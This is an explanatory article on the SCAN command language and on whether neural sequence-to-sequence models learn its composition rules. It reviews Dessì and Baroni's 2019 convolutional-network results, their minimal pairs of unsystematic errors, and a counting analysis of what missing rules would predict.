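# Errors That Do Not Follow Linguistic Structure: Minimal Pairs and Unsystematic Failures of Neural Sequence Models

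## Background: commands, actions and composition rules

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that reads one sequence of symbols and writes another. Its best-known use is machine translation, where it might read an English sentence and write a French one. To find out whether such a network learns the rules of a language or something looser, researchers often train it on a small artificial language whose rules they wrote. They then test it on sentences that were not in the training data and use its errors as evidence of what it learned.

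*CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (Dessì and Baroni, 2019) described a network that executed the command "run around right" correctly but failed on "walk around right". This pattern of errors has been a puzzle ever since. "Run" and "walk" obey exactly the same rules in the language used, so the error does not follow the language's structure. Interpreting such errors requires knowing how the language works and how earlier networks performed on it.

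### The networks

Most sequence-to-sequence models have an encoder, which turns the input words into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which writes the output from those vectors one symbol at a time. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the basic design, in which the encoder keeps a running state and updates it at every word: h(t) = f(h(t−1), w(t)), where w(t) is the vector for word number t. The decoder starts from the encoder's final state. At each step it computes a new state from its last state and last output, then uses the new state to pick the next symbol. In training, the network receives an input with its correct output, and its internal numbers are adjusted slightly to make that output more probable. Lake and Baroni repeated this 100,000 times for each network. Nobody programs rules into the network, so it must learn any rules it has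 from the examples.

Many designs add attention, which gives the decoder, at each step, a weighted sum of the encoder's states for all the input words. The weights change from step to step. Without attention, the decoder depends on the encoder's last state alone.

Three families of network matter here:

- Recurrent networks read one word at a time and carry a state forward. The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) are recurrent networks with gates that control what the state keeps.
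- Convolutional networks process a window of a few neighbouring words together, and stack layers so that the higher ones cover longer stretches.
- Transformers have no running state and no fixed window; every position draws on every other position through attention.

### The SCAN language

Lake and Baroni built SCAN, an artificial language of 20,910 commands, each paired with the one action sequence it denotes. It has 13 words and six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). The four verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" denote the matching actions. The other words modify or join:

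| Word | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| left, right | "X left": turn left, then do X | "jump left" → LTURN JUMP |
| opposite | "X opposite left": turn left two times, then do X | "jump opposite left" → LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| around | "X around left": turn left and do X, four times over | "jump around left" → LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| twice, thrice | "X twice": do X, then X again; "thrice" adds a third | "jump thrice" → JUMP JUMP JUMP |
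| and | "X and Y": do X, then Y | "walk and jump" → WALK JUMP |
| after | "X after Y": do Y, then X | "walk after jump" → JUMP WALK |

The thirteenth word, "turn", always appears with a direction and adds no action of its own, so "turn left" means LTURN and "turn around left" means four LTURNs in a row.

In the grammar, five verbs (counting "turn") combine with two directions in three ways (plain, "opposite" and "around"), which makes 30 phrases, and the four verbs that can stand alone bring the total to 34. Each phrase can be used as it is or followed by "twice" or "thrice", so there are 102 possibilities. A command is either one of these or two of them joined by "and" or "after", which gives the language 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands. The longest commands have nine words, and the longest action sequences have 48 steps.

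In the command "jump around right", "jump" gives the action JUMP and "right" gives the turn RTURN. "Around" puts the turn before the action and produces the pair four times: RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP. In "jump left after walk", "jump left" gives LTURN JUMP and "walk" gives WALK. "After" puts the second part first, so the result is WALK LTURN JUMP.

These are composition rules, which give the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its parts. Dessì and Baroni pointed out that each such rule in SCAN belongs to a single word. The reversal in the second example comes only from "after", so to find out whether a network has the reversal rule, one can look at the commands that contain "after".

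### Systematicity and interchangeable words

Systematicity means that the ability to process one combination of parts comes with the ability to process others of the same form. For example, a speaker who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" can generally also understand "the dog is awake" (*Compositionality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). Fodor and Pylyshyn brought the notion into the debate about neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where they argued that human thought has this property and that networks give no reason to expect it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) treats the question as still open.

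It is unclear how systematic natural languages are. According to the encyclopedia, people who understand "within an hour" and "without a watch" may not all understand "within a watch". This uncertainty does not arise in SCAN, because its rules fix the meaning of every combination that its grammar allows.

SCAN experiments measure behaviour, though, not whether the network's internal representations are systematic. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, warn against inferring systematic representations from systematic behaviour, or the reverse, too quickly. A network can answer correctly without systematic representations, and a network that has them can still fail if a later stage of processing corrupts them.

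Two words are interchangeable if they occur in the same contexts and obey the same rules. Lake and Baroni called such words "distributionally identical". In SCAN, "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" are interchangeable. Replacing one with another in any command gives a valid command whose action sequence differs only in the matching action. "Twice" and "thrice" are not interchangeable, because they occur in the same places but obey different rules. "Turn" is not interchangeable with the other four verbs either, for the reasons above.

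### Three splits

A split divides the commands into a training set and a test set. The choice of test commands determines what kind of generalization the test measures. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) follow Lake and Baroni in counting an answer as correct only if the whole action sequence matches. The sizes below are for the copy of SCAN distributed by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

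| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Sizes (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 80% of the language | the other 20% | 16,728 / 4,182 |
| Jump | "jump" alone, and every command without "jump" | every longer command with "jump" | 14,670 / 7,706 |
| Around-right | "around" and "right", but never "around right" | every command with a verb plus "around right" | 15,225 / 4,476 |

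The random split keeps some whole commands out of the training set, but their parts still appear there. "Jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" may be new to the network, but each half occurs 83 times in the training set. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this tests only the weakest level of systematicity, in which familiar words appear in new combinations but always in positions where the network has already seen them.

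In the jump split, Lake and Baroni repeated the bare command "jump" until it made up about a tenth of the training examples, so that the network would at least learn the word well. The training set contains 13,204 distinct commands plus 1,466 extra copies of "jump".

Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) introduced the around-right split in *Rearranging the Familiar*. They wanted a test in which every word is thoroughly familiar and only the combination is new. They also removed all commands with "turn around right" from the training and test sets, because "turn" behaves differently from the other verbs and the networks did better without those commands.

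A learner that has the composition rules should score 100% on all three splits. For "jump twice", it needs the meaning of "jump", which it gets from the bare command, and the rule for "twice", which it can learn from thousands of commands with other verbs. For "walk around right", it needs to know that "around" means four rounds of turning and acting, which "walk around left" shows, and that "right" means RTURN, which "walk right" shows.

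Both cases involve an assumption about which rules the learner infers. Lake and Baroni list separate rules for "around left" and "around right". A learner that stored only the first, as a rule about left turns, could not apply it to the second. Expecting 100% assumes a general rule for "around" that works with either direction, and the evidence for such a rule is that "left" and "right" mirror each other everywhere else in the language. In the jump split, the learner has to treat "jump" as the same kind of word as "walk", but Bastings and colleagues object that the training data contain no evidence that "jump" is a verb. There is arguably one weak clue, which is that only the four verbs can form a one-word command.

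The two harder splits also differ in which verbs are interchangeable in training. In the jump split, "walk", "look" and "run" occur in identical contexts, but "jump" does not. In the around-right split, all four verbs occur in identical contexts, so swapping "walk" and "run", for example, throughout the training set gives the same set of commands.

### What recurrent networks did

These are the best average accuracies that the three groups obtained with recurrent networks:

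| Network | Random | Jump | Around-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Lake and Baroni; Loula and colleagues) | 99.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GRU (Bastings and colleagues) | 100% | 12.5% | no result |

The networks made very few errors on the random split, and they did not need to train on 80% of the commands to do well. Lake and Baroni's best all-round LSTM reached about 93% correct after training on 4% of them. The same LSTM averaged 0.08% correct on the jump split. In the run Lake and Baroni examined, it got two of 7,706 composed commands right: "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". The GRU did better at 12.5%, but its accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points over three runs.

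Lake and Baroni looked for the cause by comparing the encoder's final states for different commands. They used cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and values near 0 mean no relation. The nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. So the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, and what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice". With 8 composed "jump" commands added to training, the network that had done best on this split got 38.3% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that applied rules to whole classes of words should not need to accumulate examples in this way.

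Loula and colleagues thought the jump result was arguably a problem of learning a new word from poor exposure more than a failure to compose. The around-right split rules out that explanation, and the LSTM still scored only 2.5% (standard deviation 2.7). The same design scored 98.4% on a milder split, which held back only "jump around right" and kept "around right" with the other three verbs in training. It could extend a pattern from one verb to another, but it could not build the pattern from "around" and "right" when the two never appeared together in training. Training on commands with a single verb, such as "look around right", was enough to bring accuracy on "jump around right" close to perfect, though here too it rose gradually, reaching about 70% after 64 such examples.

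Lake and Baroni ran a variant of the jump split with "turn left" as the isolated command, and their LSTM averaged 90% accuracy, probably because LTURN appears in the outputs of many other training commands. In the run they inspected, all 45 errors were on commands that joined two phrases, one of which was "turn left" (22 cases) or "turn left thrice" (23 cases). The network correctly executed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the simpler "jump right and turn left". Loula and colleagues found a similar error in their network, which correctly executed "jump right after walk around right" but turned left at one of the four turns when given "walk around right" by itself.

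A score of 100% on SCAN doesn't prove that a model has learned the rules. Bastings and colleagues cut the connections that feed a GRU's previous outputs back into its decoder, and it still scored 100% on the random split. When they reversed the task, so that the network had to recover a command from its actions, the same design scored 51.2%. They concluded that simple strategies, such as translating a command word by word, can do well on SCAN.

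### Two kinds of minimal pair

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in only one element. In language model research, the term usually means a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie". *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) takes this example from BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Marvin and Linzen introduced this method for systematic tests of language models in 2018, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026).

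The minimal pairs that Dessì and Baroni found consist of two valid SCAN commands that differ in one interchangeable word, such as "look twice" and "run twice". A network that follows the rules should treat the two commands alike, whereas a model that has learned the grammar should treat the two sentences with Angela and Connie differently. If a network has learned both verbs and the rule for "twice", it gets both commands right, and if it lacks only that rule, it should get both wrong. Neither case explains why a network would get one command right and the other wrong.

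## The 2019 experiment and its minimal pairs

Dessì and Baroni came across their minimal pairs while testing whether a convolutional network would handle SCAN better than recurrent networks had. It did far better but still made many errors, so they looked at which commands it got wrong. They presented the results in a short paper at the 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Florence.

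### The network

In *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), Gehring, Auli and colleagues designed an encoder-decoder for machine translation with no recurrent parts. Dessì and Baroni used the existing implementation in version 0.6.0 of Facebook's fairseq toolkit and left most settings at their defaults.

Each layer of the encoder processes a window of k neighbouring vectors, where k is the kernel width. A stack of L layers covers 1 + L(k − 1) positions, so six layers of width 5 cover 25. The longest SCAN command has nine words, so an encoder of that size can relate any word in a command to any other. The decoder works the same way, except that its window covers only the actions it has already produced.

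Three other parts matter for the results:

- Every word and action vector includes a learned vector for its position, which gives the network information about order.
- Each convolution produces two vectors, A and B, and the layer passes on A × σ(B), where σ squeezes every number in B into the range from 0 to 1. B therefore works as a gate on A.
- Every decoder layer has its own attention, so a six-layer decoder draws on the command six times for each action it writes.

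According to *Compositionality decomposed*, also from 2019, this design has a built-in bias towards compositional representations because it applies the same local operation repeatedly at higher levels. This bias is a reason to expect good results from the design.

### Training and search

Like Lake and Baroni, Dessì and Baroni trained each network on 100,000 commands drawn at random, with replacement, from the training set. In the jump split, this is about seven draws per training example. "Walk" and "run" appear in equally many training commands, but because the draws are random, one of them will come up slightly more often than the other in any single training run.

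They tried every combination of these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Symbols per training batch | 25, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1000 |
| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 |
| Numbers per layer vector | 128, 256, 512 |
| Layers | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Kernel width | 3, 4, 5 |
| Dropout (share of values set to zero at random in training) | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |

This makes 2,430 configurations, or "about 2.5K" in the paper. They ran each with five seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, for a total of 12,150 networks per split.

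Researchers usually choose settings on a validation set of held-out examples that resemble the training data. Dessì and Baroni considered this unsuitable for SCAN, because the test commands differ systematically from the training commands. For their headline figures, they instead chose the configuration with the highest test accuracy on each split. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, followed the same procedure and explained that it can establish that at least some configurations can generalize in this way. The figures therefore somewhat overestimate the accuracy one would get by choosing settings without the test set.

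### Accuracy

The figures are means over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets where the paper gives them. The recurrent results are the best from earlier work.

| Network | Random | Jump | Around-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent network | 100% | 12.5% (6.6) | 2.5% (2.7) |
| Convolutional, best configuration for each split | 100% (0.0) | 69.2% (8.2) | 56.7% (10.2) |
| Convolutional, best single configuration overall | 99.92% | 60.67% | 53.25% |

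The best single configuration had six layers of width 5. It ranked 13th on the random split, 32nd on the jump split and 2nd on the around-right split, so the good results do not depend on tuning the network separately for each test. On the jump split, though, it scored nearly nine points below the best configuration for that split.

Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, points out that chance accuracy on these splits is practically zero. The correct output for "jump around right" has eight actions, each chosen from six, so even a random guess of the right length would succeed about once in 1.7 million tries. A network that gets more than half of such commands right has clearly learned something that carries over to them.

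The comparison with recurrent networks is looser than it looks in the table. The best convolutional network had about four times as many parameters as Lake and Baroni's LSTM, and Lake and Baroni searched only 180 configurations. A comparison at equal depth would not have been straightforward either, because in informal trials shallow convolutional networks could not handle even the random split. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by a lucky configuration. On the around-right split, the least stable of the three, all ten of the best configurations scored well above the recurrent network.

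The advantage did not extend to longer action sequences. Dessì and Baroni also tried a split in which the test commands require longer sequences than any in training. The network's accuracy was near 0%, while recurrent networks had reached 20.8%. The network had no useful position vectors for steps beyond the lengths it was trained on.

Baroni wrote that he and Dessì had not managed to explain from the architecture why convolution helped so much elsewhere. Chaabouni and colleagues later suspected that the limited window and the gates were responsible. Adding similar features to a transformer raised its accuracy on the jump split from 3.4% to 43.0%.

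### The error profile

The network's accuracy of 69.2% is between what we would expect from a network with all the right rules and from one with none. Dessì and Baroni first guessed that the network had learned some of the rules. For example, it might have learned the rule for "twice" but not the one for "thrice", and so failed whenever "thrice" appeared.

Because each composition rule in SCAN belongs to a single word, they could check this by sorting the errors by word. For each word w, they calculated:

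error share of w = (test commands containing w that the network got wrong) / (all test commands containing w)

These shares make up the network's error profile. If the network lacked only the rule for "thrice", the share for "thrice" would be close to 100% and far above the rest. Dessì and Baroni plotted the profile for their best networks and found it "relatively stable across command words", meaning that the shares were similar and no word stood out as the source of the errors. They concluded that the errors "cut across composition rules".

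Every test command in the jump split contains "jump", so the error share of "jump" equals the overall error rate, about 31% at the reported mean accuracy. A flat profile means that "twice", "thrice", "after", "left" and the other words also have error shares near 31%. In the around-right split, every test command contains "around" and "right", so both have an error share of about 43%.

"Relatively stable" is Dessì and Baroni's judgement from a plot, and they set no threshold for it. The measure is also coarse, because it counts whole commands. In the jump split, 7,686 of the 7,706 test commands consist of two phrases joined by "and" or "after", so an error in one phrase also counts against the words in the other. This tends to even out the shares and could hide moderate differences between words, but not a missing rule, because a network without the rule for "thrice" would fail on practically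 every command containing the word.

Errors on SCAN can be much more concentrated than this, as they were when Lake and Baroni held out "turn left".

### The two minimal pairs

A flat profile leaves open the possibility that particular combinations of words cause trouble. Dessì and Baroni read through the errors and found "no traces of systematicity". They write that they often found minimal pairs with one success and one failure, and they give two examples:

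| Split | Command | Correct output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | "jump left after walk" | WALK LTURN JUMP | correct |
| Jump | "jump left after run" | RUN LTURN JUMP | the jump is missing |
| Around-right | "run around right" | RTURN RUN, four times | correct |
| Around-right | "walk around right" | RTURN WALK, four times | the output ends too early |

In the first pair, the network got "jump left after walk" right, although it had been trained on "jump" only as a one-word command. It had to produce JUMP for "jump", put the left turn before it, and place both after the walk.

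"Jump left after run" requires the same steps, with RUN in place of WALK. This time the network left out the jump. Dessì and Baroni describe the error but don't print the output, which was RUN LTURN if the rest was correct.

This error is strange because the network failed on a part of the command that hadn't changed. The word that changed is "run", which appears in 5,943 of the training commands, exactly as many as "walk", including close relatives of the failed command such as "look left after run". The network got the jump wrong, even though "jump left" is the same in both commands. Difficulty with the new word "jump" can't explain the failure by itself, because the network handled "jump left" in the first command. A problem with "run" or "after" doesn't explain it either, since the training set contains many commands that combine them.

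In the second pair, the verb that differs is part of the phrase the network gets wrong. The phrase "around right" did not appear in training, but for "run around right" the network correctly wrote RTURN RUN four times. For "walk around right" it should have written RTURN WALK four times, but it stopped before writing all eight actions. Dessì and Baroni do not say how far it got.

The success with "run" shows that this network could combine "around" and "right" and produce a sequence of eight actions. "Walk" was just as familiar as "run". The LSTM that Loula and colleagues tested had also failed on "walk around right", but it turned the wrong way once instead of stopping early.

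"Run" is on the failing side of the first pair and the successful side of the second. The two pairs come from networks trained on different splits, so this reversal does not show that the verbs are equally hard. A single network could still do consistently worse with one of them. The error profile is better evidence, since it also covers the verbs.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reported in 2026 that a network trained specifically to compose could also interpret a string correctly and then fail on a slightly modified version of it.

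### Variation across seeds

On the random split, the ten best configurations all gave nearly the same accuracy in every run. On the jump split, accuracy was fairly similar across these configurations but varied a lot between seeds. On the around-right split, it varied with both configuration and seed.

The standard deviation in accuracy is 8.2 points on the jump split, or about 630 commands, and 10.2 points on the around-right split, or about 460 commands. Two networks with the same design and the same split can therefore easily give different outputs for hundreds of commands. Networks whose accuracies differ by one standard deviation differ on at least this many commands, and may differ on more because each can fail on commands the other gets right.

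### Kernel width

Dessì and Baroni suspected that wide kernels, which process several neighbouring words together, might explain the network's success by letting it learn templates such as "X around left", where X is a verb. To test this, they took the best single configuration and varied the kernel widths of the encoder and decoder separately, from 1 to 5.

On the random split, wider windows gave better results in both the encoder and the decoder, as expected. The trend was less clear on the jump split, though the narrowest combination was still the worst and the widest the best. On the around-right split, a wide encoder also helped, but the best decoder width was 1, the narrowest possible. With this combination, around-right accuracy exceeded the best jump-split result of 69.2%. The main search had only covered widths of 3 to 5, so the headline figure of 56.7% understates the accuracy this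 architecture can reach on around-right commands.

That result is hard to explain. A decoder of width 1 receives the last action it wrote, its current position, and what attention retrieves from the command. It has no direct record of earlier actions, and it lacks the history of earlier attention that, as Gehring and colleagues describe, a wider decoder receives from the previous k − 1 steps. One would expect such a decoder to lose count when repeating something four times. Loula and colleagues had already found signs that repetition was a problem for recurrent networks. Their LSTM scored 47.6% on a similar split for "opposite right", which takes fewer steps, against 2.5% for "around right". Dessì and Baroni checked whether the length of the command or of the output accounted for the difference between the two splits, found no evidence that it did, and wrote that they had no explanation.

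An earlier proposal by Bastings and colleagues may be relevant. They suggested that less powerful decoders do better on SCAN when they have attention, because a powerful one can pick up accidental regularities in the training outputs. In their GRU networks too, weakening the decoder helped on one split and hurt on another. Cutting the decoder off from its previous outputs raised accuracy from 59.1% to 90.8% when "turn left" was the held-out command, but lowered it from 12.5% to 0.7% on the jump split.

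Decoder width also affected the kinds of errors the models made. Narrow decoders tended to skip whole chunks, for example by turning and jumping three times instead of four for "jump around right". Wide decoders were more likely to substitute one action for another, such as a left turn for a right turn. Dessì and Baroni call this observation impressionistic, but they support it by showing that, on both splits, the difference in length between the wrong output and the correct one varied much more with narrow decoders.

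So the errors had some regularity, even though the words in a command did not predict them. This regularity is only a tendency, however. Both failures in the minimal pairs are omissions, which are associated with narrow decoders, yet every network in the main search had a kernel width of at least 3.

### Attention

Dessì and Baroni also tested whether the network needed attention in all six decoder layers. They kept it in only the first layer, then the first two, and so on, and did the same starting from the top layer. Removing attention from some layers made almost no difference on the random split. Accuracy generally fell sharply on the jump and around-right splits, although on each split one reduced version did as well as the full network.

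Attention in several layers therefore seems to help with the harder splits, but it isn't necessary. The exceptions also make it hard to say what the additional layers contribute, because if each one did something separate and essential, no reduced version should have matched the full network.

### What the paper leaves open

The paper has about four pages of text and is mainly about the difference in accuracy between two kinds of network. It covers the minimal pairs in only a few sentences and leaves out several details a reader would want.

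Dessì and Baroni write that such pairs occur "often" but give no count. The SCAN grammar shows how many there could be. In the jump split, 21 phrases contain "jump" and 21 contain "walk", counting those with "twice" or "thrice". Two joining words and two possible orders give 21 × 21 × 2 × 2 = 1,764 test commands that combine the two verbs. Another 1,764 combine "jump" with "run", and 1,764 more combine it with "look". Pairing these commands gives 3 × 1,764 = 5,292 pairs that differ only in a familiar verb. A similar count for the around-right split gives 12,330 pairs, so two examples reveal very little about how the network did on the rest.

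The paper also reports no statistical test for the pairs or the error profile. A network that fails on about a third of its test commands will produce some split pairs whatever causes its errors, and the paper does not estimate how many to expect.

Dessì and Baroni also do not report whether they checked for search failures. A decoder that outputs one action at a time can miss the sequence to which the network assigns the highest probability. Lake and Baroni had ruled this out for their recurrent networks by comparing the probability of the wrong output with that of the correct one. The same comparison for "walk around right" would have shown whether the network gave the shortened sequence a higher probability than the full one.

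Dessì and Baroni trained five networks for every configuration, each with a different seed. Their most important omission is that they do not report whether the same pairs failed in all five. If "jump left after run" failed every time and "jump left after walk" never did, the cause would have to be something all five networks shared, such as the architecture or the training set. If different pairs failed under each seed, the errors would depend on the random starting values or on the random draw of training commands.

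## What the partial-rules hypothesis predicts

Dessì and Baroni rejected the partial-rules hypothesis, that their network had learned some composition rules and missed others, because the network's error profile was flat. They did not work out what profile the hypothesis predicts. In SCAN this requires only counting, because the grammar is finite and each missing rule would cause errors on a definite number of test commands.

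### Counting the commands

A SCAN command consists of one phrase, or of two phrases joined by "and" or "after", and there are 102 possible phrases. If a network fails every command that contains any of k particular phrases, the number of failed commands is

N(k) = k + 2 × (102² − (102 − k)²)

The first k counts the phrases used alone. The bracket counts all ordered pairs of phrases, minus those that contain none of the k phrases, and the factor of two accounts for the two joining words. As a check, 21 phrases contain "jump", and N(21) is 7,707. Removing the bare command "jump", which is in the training set, leaves 7,706, the size of the jump test set in the copy that TensorFlow distributes.

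Suppose a network has every rule except the one for "thrice". Of the 102 phrases, 68 do not contain "thrice", and 14 of these contain "jump". The test set therefore has 13 + 2 × (68² − 54²) = 3,429 commands without "thrice", where 13 counts the "jump" phrases other than "jump" alone. The network fails the other 4,277 commands, which all contain "thrice", so its accuracy is 44.5%.

Other words also appear in commands with errors, because they occur alongside "thrice". "And" occurs in 3,843 test commands, and 2,135 of these contain "thrice", so its error share is 56%. "Twice" has a lower share, 40%, because a phrase can contain "twice" or "thrice" but not both, so a command with "twice" in one half can have "thrice" only in the other half.

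This version of the hypothesis is not very plausible, though. The training set is full of commands like "walk thrice", and a network that couldn't handle "thrice" at all would do badly in training too. Dessì and Baroni meant something milder, such as a network that executes "jump twice" but fails "jump thrice" because it never formed a general rule for "X thrice". Such a network could still handle "jump and walk thrice", where "thrice" applies to a familiar verb.

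Seven phrases apply "thrice" to "jump", from "jump thrice" to "jump around right thrice". N(7) is 2,765, so this network fails 35.9% of the test commands. It fails about 65% of the commands with "thrice" and 22% of those with "twice". The same calculation works for the other words. For example, if "around" fails only when it applies to "jump", six phrases are affected and the network fails 2,382 commands.

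The table gives the predicted accuracy and error shares, in per cent, for these three cases and for errors unrelated to the words. The error rate in the last column is the observed mean.

| | No rule for "thrice" | "Thrice" fails on "jump" | "Around" fails on "jump" | Errors unrelated to words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44.5 | 64.1 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| thrice | 100 | 65 | 31 | 31 |
| twice | 40 | 22 | 31 | 31 |
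| around | 56 | 36 | 62 | 31 |
| opposite | 56 | 36 | 19 | 31 |
| left, right | 56 | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| and, after | 56 | 36 | 31 | 31 |
| walk, look, run, turn | 56 | 33 | 29 | 31 |

A network that fails only on "jump around" would score 69.1%, and the observed mean was 69.2%, so accuracy alone can't exclude a missing rule. The error profile can exclude it, because such a network would have an error share of 62% for "around" and 19% for "opposite", which are too different to be described as stable across words.

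Accuracy limits how many rules can be missing. The observed mean corresponds to about 2,373 errors. Missing the rule for "around" or "opposite" would cause 2,382 errors, the fewest for any single word. Missing the rules for any two words would cause at least 4,257 errors and lower accuracy to 45% or less, even if both failed only on "jump". So if rules belong to single words and a missing rule always causes failure, a typical network in this experiment could be missing at most one rule.

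### What a flat profile can hide

This reasoning assumes, as Dessì and Baroni do, that each rule belongs to one word. But Lake and Baroni list separate rules for "around left" and "around right", and for "opposite left" and "opposite right". A network could learn some of these two-word rules but not others.

Suppose a network fails only on "jump around left" and "jump opposite right". Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", so six phrases are affected and accuracy is again 69.1%. But now the errors are spread out. "Around" and "opposite" each have an error share of 40%, "left" and "right" each have 33%, and every other word except "jump" has between 29% and 31%. On a bar chart, these shares might well look "relatively stable", although the network is missing exactly two rules from Lake and Baroni's list.

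With a rule that depends on combinations, the profile can even be perfectly flat. In the following example a network receives nine commands, each with one, two or three jumps after another action:

| | walk | look | run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jump after ..." | fails | correct | correct |
| "jump twice after ..." | correct | fails | correct |
| "jump thrice after ..." | correct | correct | fails |

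For each of the words "walk", "look", "run", "twice", "thrice", "jump" and "after", the network fails on 33% of the commands containing it, close to the real network's 31%. Yet a simple rule predicts every error: the network fails when a command combines one jump with "walk", two jumps with "look" or three jumps with "run". The profile doesn't show this rule because each word's error share averages over everything else in the command.

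Geneticists have the same problem when two genes jointly affect a disease. *An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* uses a model from Culverhouse and colleagues in which each gene has three forms. The risk of disease is 4K for AA with bb and for aa with BB, 2K for Aa with Bb, and zero for all other combinations. If the forms of each gene occur in the proportions 1:2:1, every form has the same average risk, K, so only an analysis of both genes together can detect the pattern.

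*GAMETES*, a paper on generating such models, calls an interaction "pure" if none of the factors has an effect by itself, and "strict" if no smaller group of the factors predicts the outcome either. A search through all pairs of words would miss a strict rule involving three SCAN words. SCAN has 13 words, which make 78 pairs and 286 triples. One can examine them all, but with so many, some will look uneven by chance.

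There is also reason to think that combinations of rules cause errors. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) distinguish the individual rules that generate an example, called atoms, from the ways those rules combine, called compounds. They count 38 rules in SCAN, and they built splits of it in which atoms are about equally frequent in training and test but compound frequencies differ as much as possible. An LSTM with attention scored 99.9% on a random split and 6.1% on these, and a transformer fell from 100% to 1.1%. Since the networks had seen all the rules, the difficulty must lie largely in combining them. An error profile by word covers only something close to the atoms.

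Lake and Baroni's turn-left experiment, in which all 45 errors involved "turn left" or "turn left thrice", shows that errors can depend on particular phrases without resulting from a missing rule. By the formula above, 406 of the test commands join "turn left thrice" with another phrase or with itself. The network failed about 23 of these and got roughly 94% right, so it could usually execute the phrases involved in its errors.

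Averaging over networks can also produce a flat profile. Suppose four networks each fail to apply a different word to "jump": "twice", "thrice", "around" or "opposite". Each network has a very uneven profile, but when averaged over the four, the error shares all lie between 31% and 38%, and the mean accuracy is 66.6%. Dessì and Baroni do not say whether their profile shows single networks or averages over seeds. If it shows averages, it is weaker evidence against the partial-rules hypothesis than it appears.

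### What minimal pairs add

Each minimal pair can be seen as one frame with two fillers. A frame is a command with a gap for an interchangeable word, such as "jump left after ...". *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the whole jump task this way, as a set of templates combined with every possible choice of action words. The two commands in a pair have the same frame, so they have the same length and the same modifiers in the same positions, and their outputs have the same length and require the same operations.

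A missing rule for any word in the frame therefore affects both commands, even in the network that lacks two of Lake and Baroni's two-word rules and has an almost flat profile. None of the networks with missing rules would get one command in a pair right and the other wrong. If errors were unrelated to the words and independent of each other, about 2 × 0.308 × 0.692 = 43% of pairs would have exactly one error, or some 2,256 of the 5,292 pairs in the jump split.

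Two examples are enough to refute a hypothesis that predicts no split pairs, so the minimal pairs matter more to Dessì and Baroni's argument than their number suggests. The averaging problem also doesn't affect them, provided both results come from the same network.

A supporter of partial rules can reply that the network lacks one rule and also makes occasional slips. Suppose it always fails on "jump around" and fails a random 5% of the other commands. It would then split about 360 pairs, so anyone reading through the errors would find plenty of examples like the two in the paper. We could distinguish this network from one whose errors are entirely unrelated to the words by checking whether the number of split pairs is nearer 360 or 2,256, but Dessì and Baroni say only that they found such pairs often.

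SCAN's symmetry also limits what can cause a network to split a minimal pair. In the jump split, exchanging "walk" with "run" and WALK with RUN leaves the set of training commands unchanged. The network's starting values are random and contain no information about either verb. The two commands in a minimal pair must therefore have exactly the same chance of success over all possible seeds. If a particular network splits them, the cause must be its random starting values or its random sample of training commands. If Dessì and Baroni used the same sample for all seeds, that sample could have favored the same command in all five networks.

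Minimal pairs leave open whether the network follows its own rules, which treat the verbs differently. Perhaps it learned "run around right" as one pattern and failed to learn "walk around right" as another. Such rules would be pointless in SCAN, but a network might still have them, and it would then get one command in a pair right and the other wrong in a completely predictable way.

The simplest rule of this kind would show up in the error profile. In the around-right split, 1,173 of the 4,476 test commands contain "walk around right". A network that failed on exactly these commands would have an error share of 64% for "walk" and 14% for each of the other three verbs. In the jump split, a network that dropped the jump whenever "run" appeared in the command would have an error share of 100% for "run" and 0% for "walk". Neither pattern fits a profile that is flat across verbs, again assuming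 that the profile comes from a single network.

The evidence from Loula and colleagues on such verb-by-verb rules is mixed. They describe their LSTM's success in extending "around right" from one verb to another as a kind of analogy, but its gradual improvement suggested to them that it was accumulating evidence about specific cases. This is only indirect evidence about the convolutional network, because theirs was recurrent and saw "around right" in training.

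More complicated rules pass both tests. In the nine-command example, each row is a frame and each frame gives three pairs. Six of the nine pairs split, and the profile is perfectly flat. An observer with only these two facts would wrongly conclude that the errors were unsystematic. The split pairs show that the errors do not follow the rules of the language, in which "walk", "look" and "run" behave alike. To show that the errors are unsystematic, one would also have to show that no combination of words predicts them.

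### Testing for effects of words and frames

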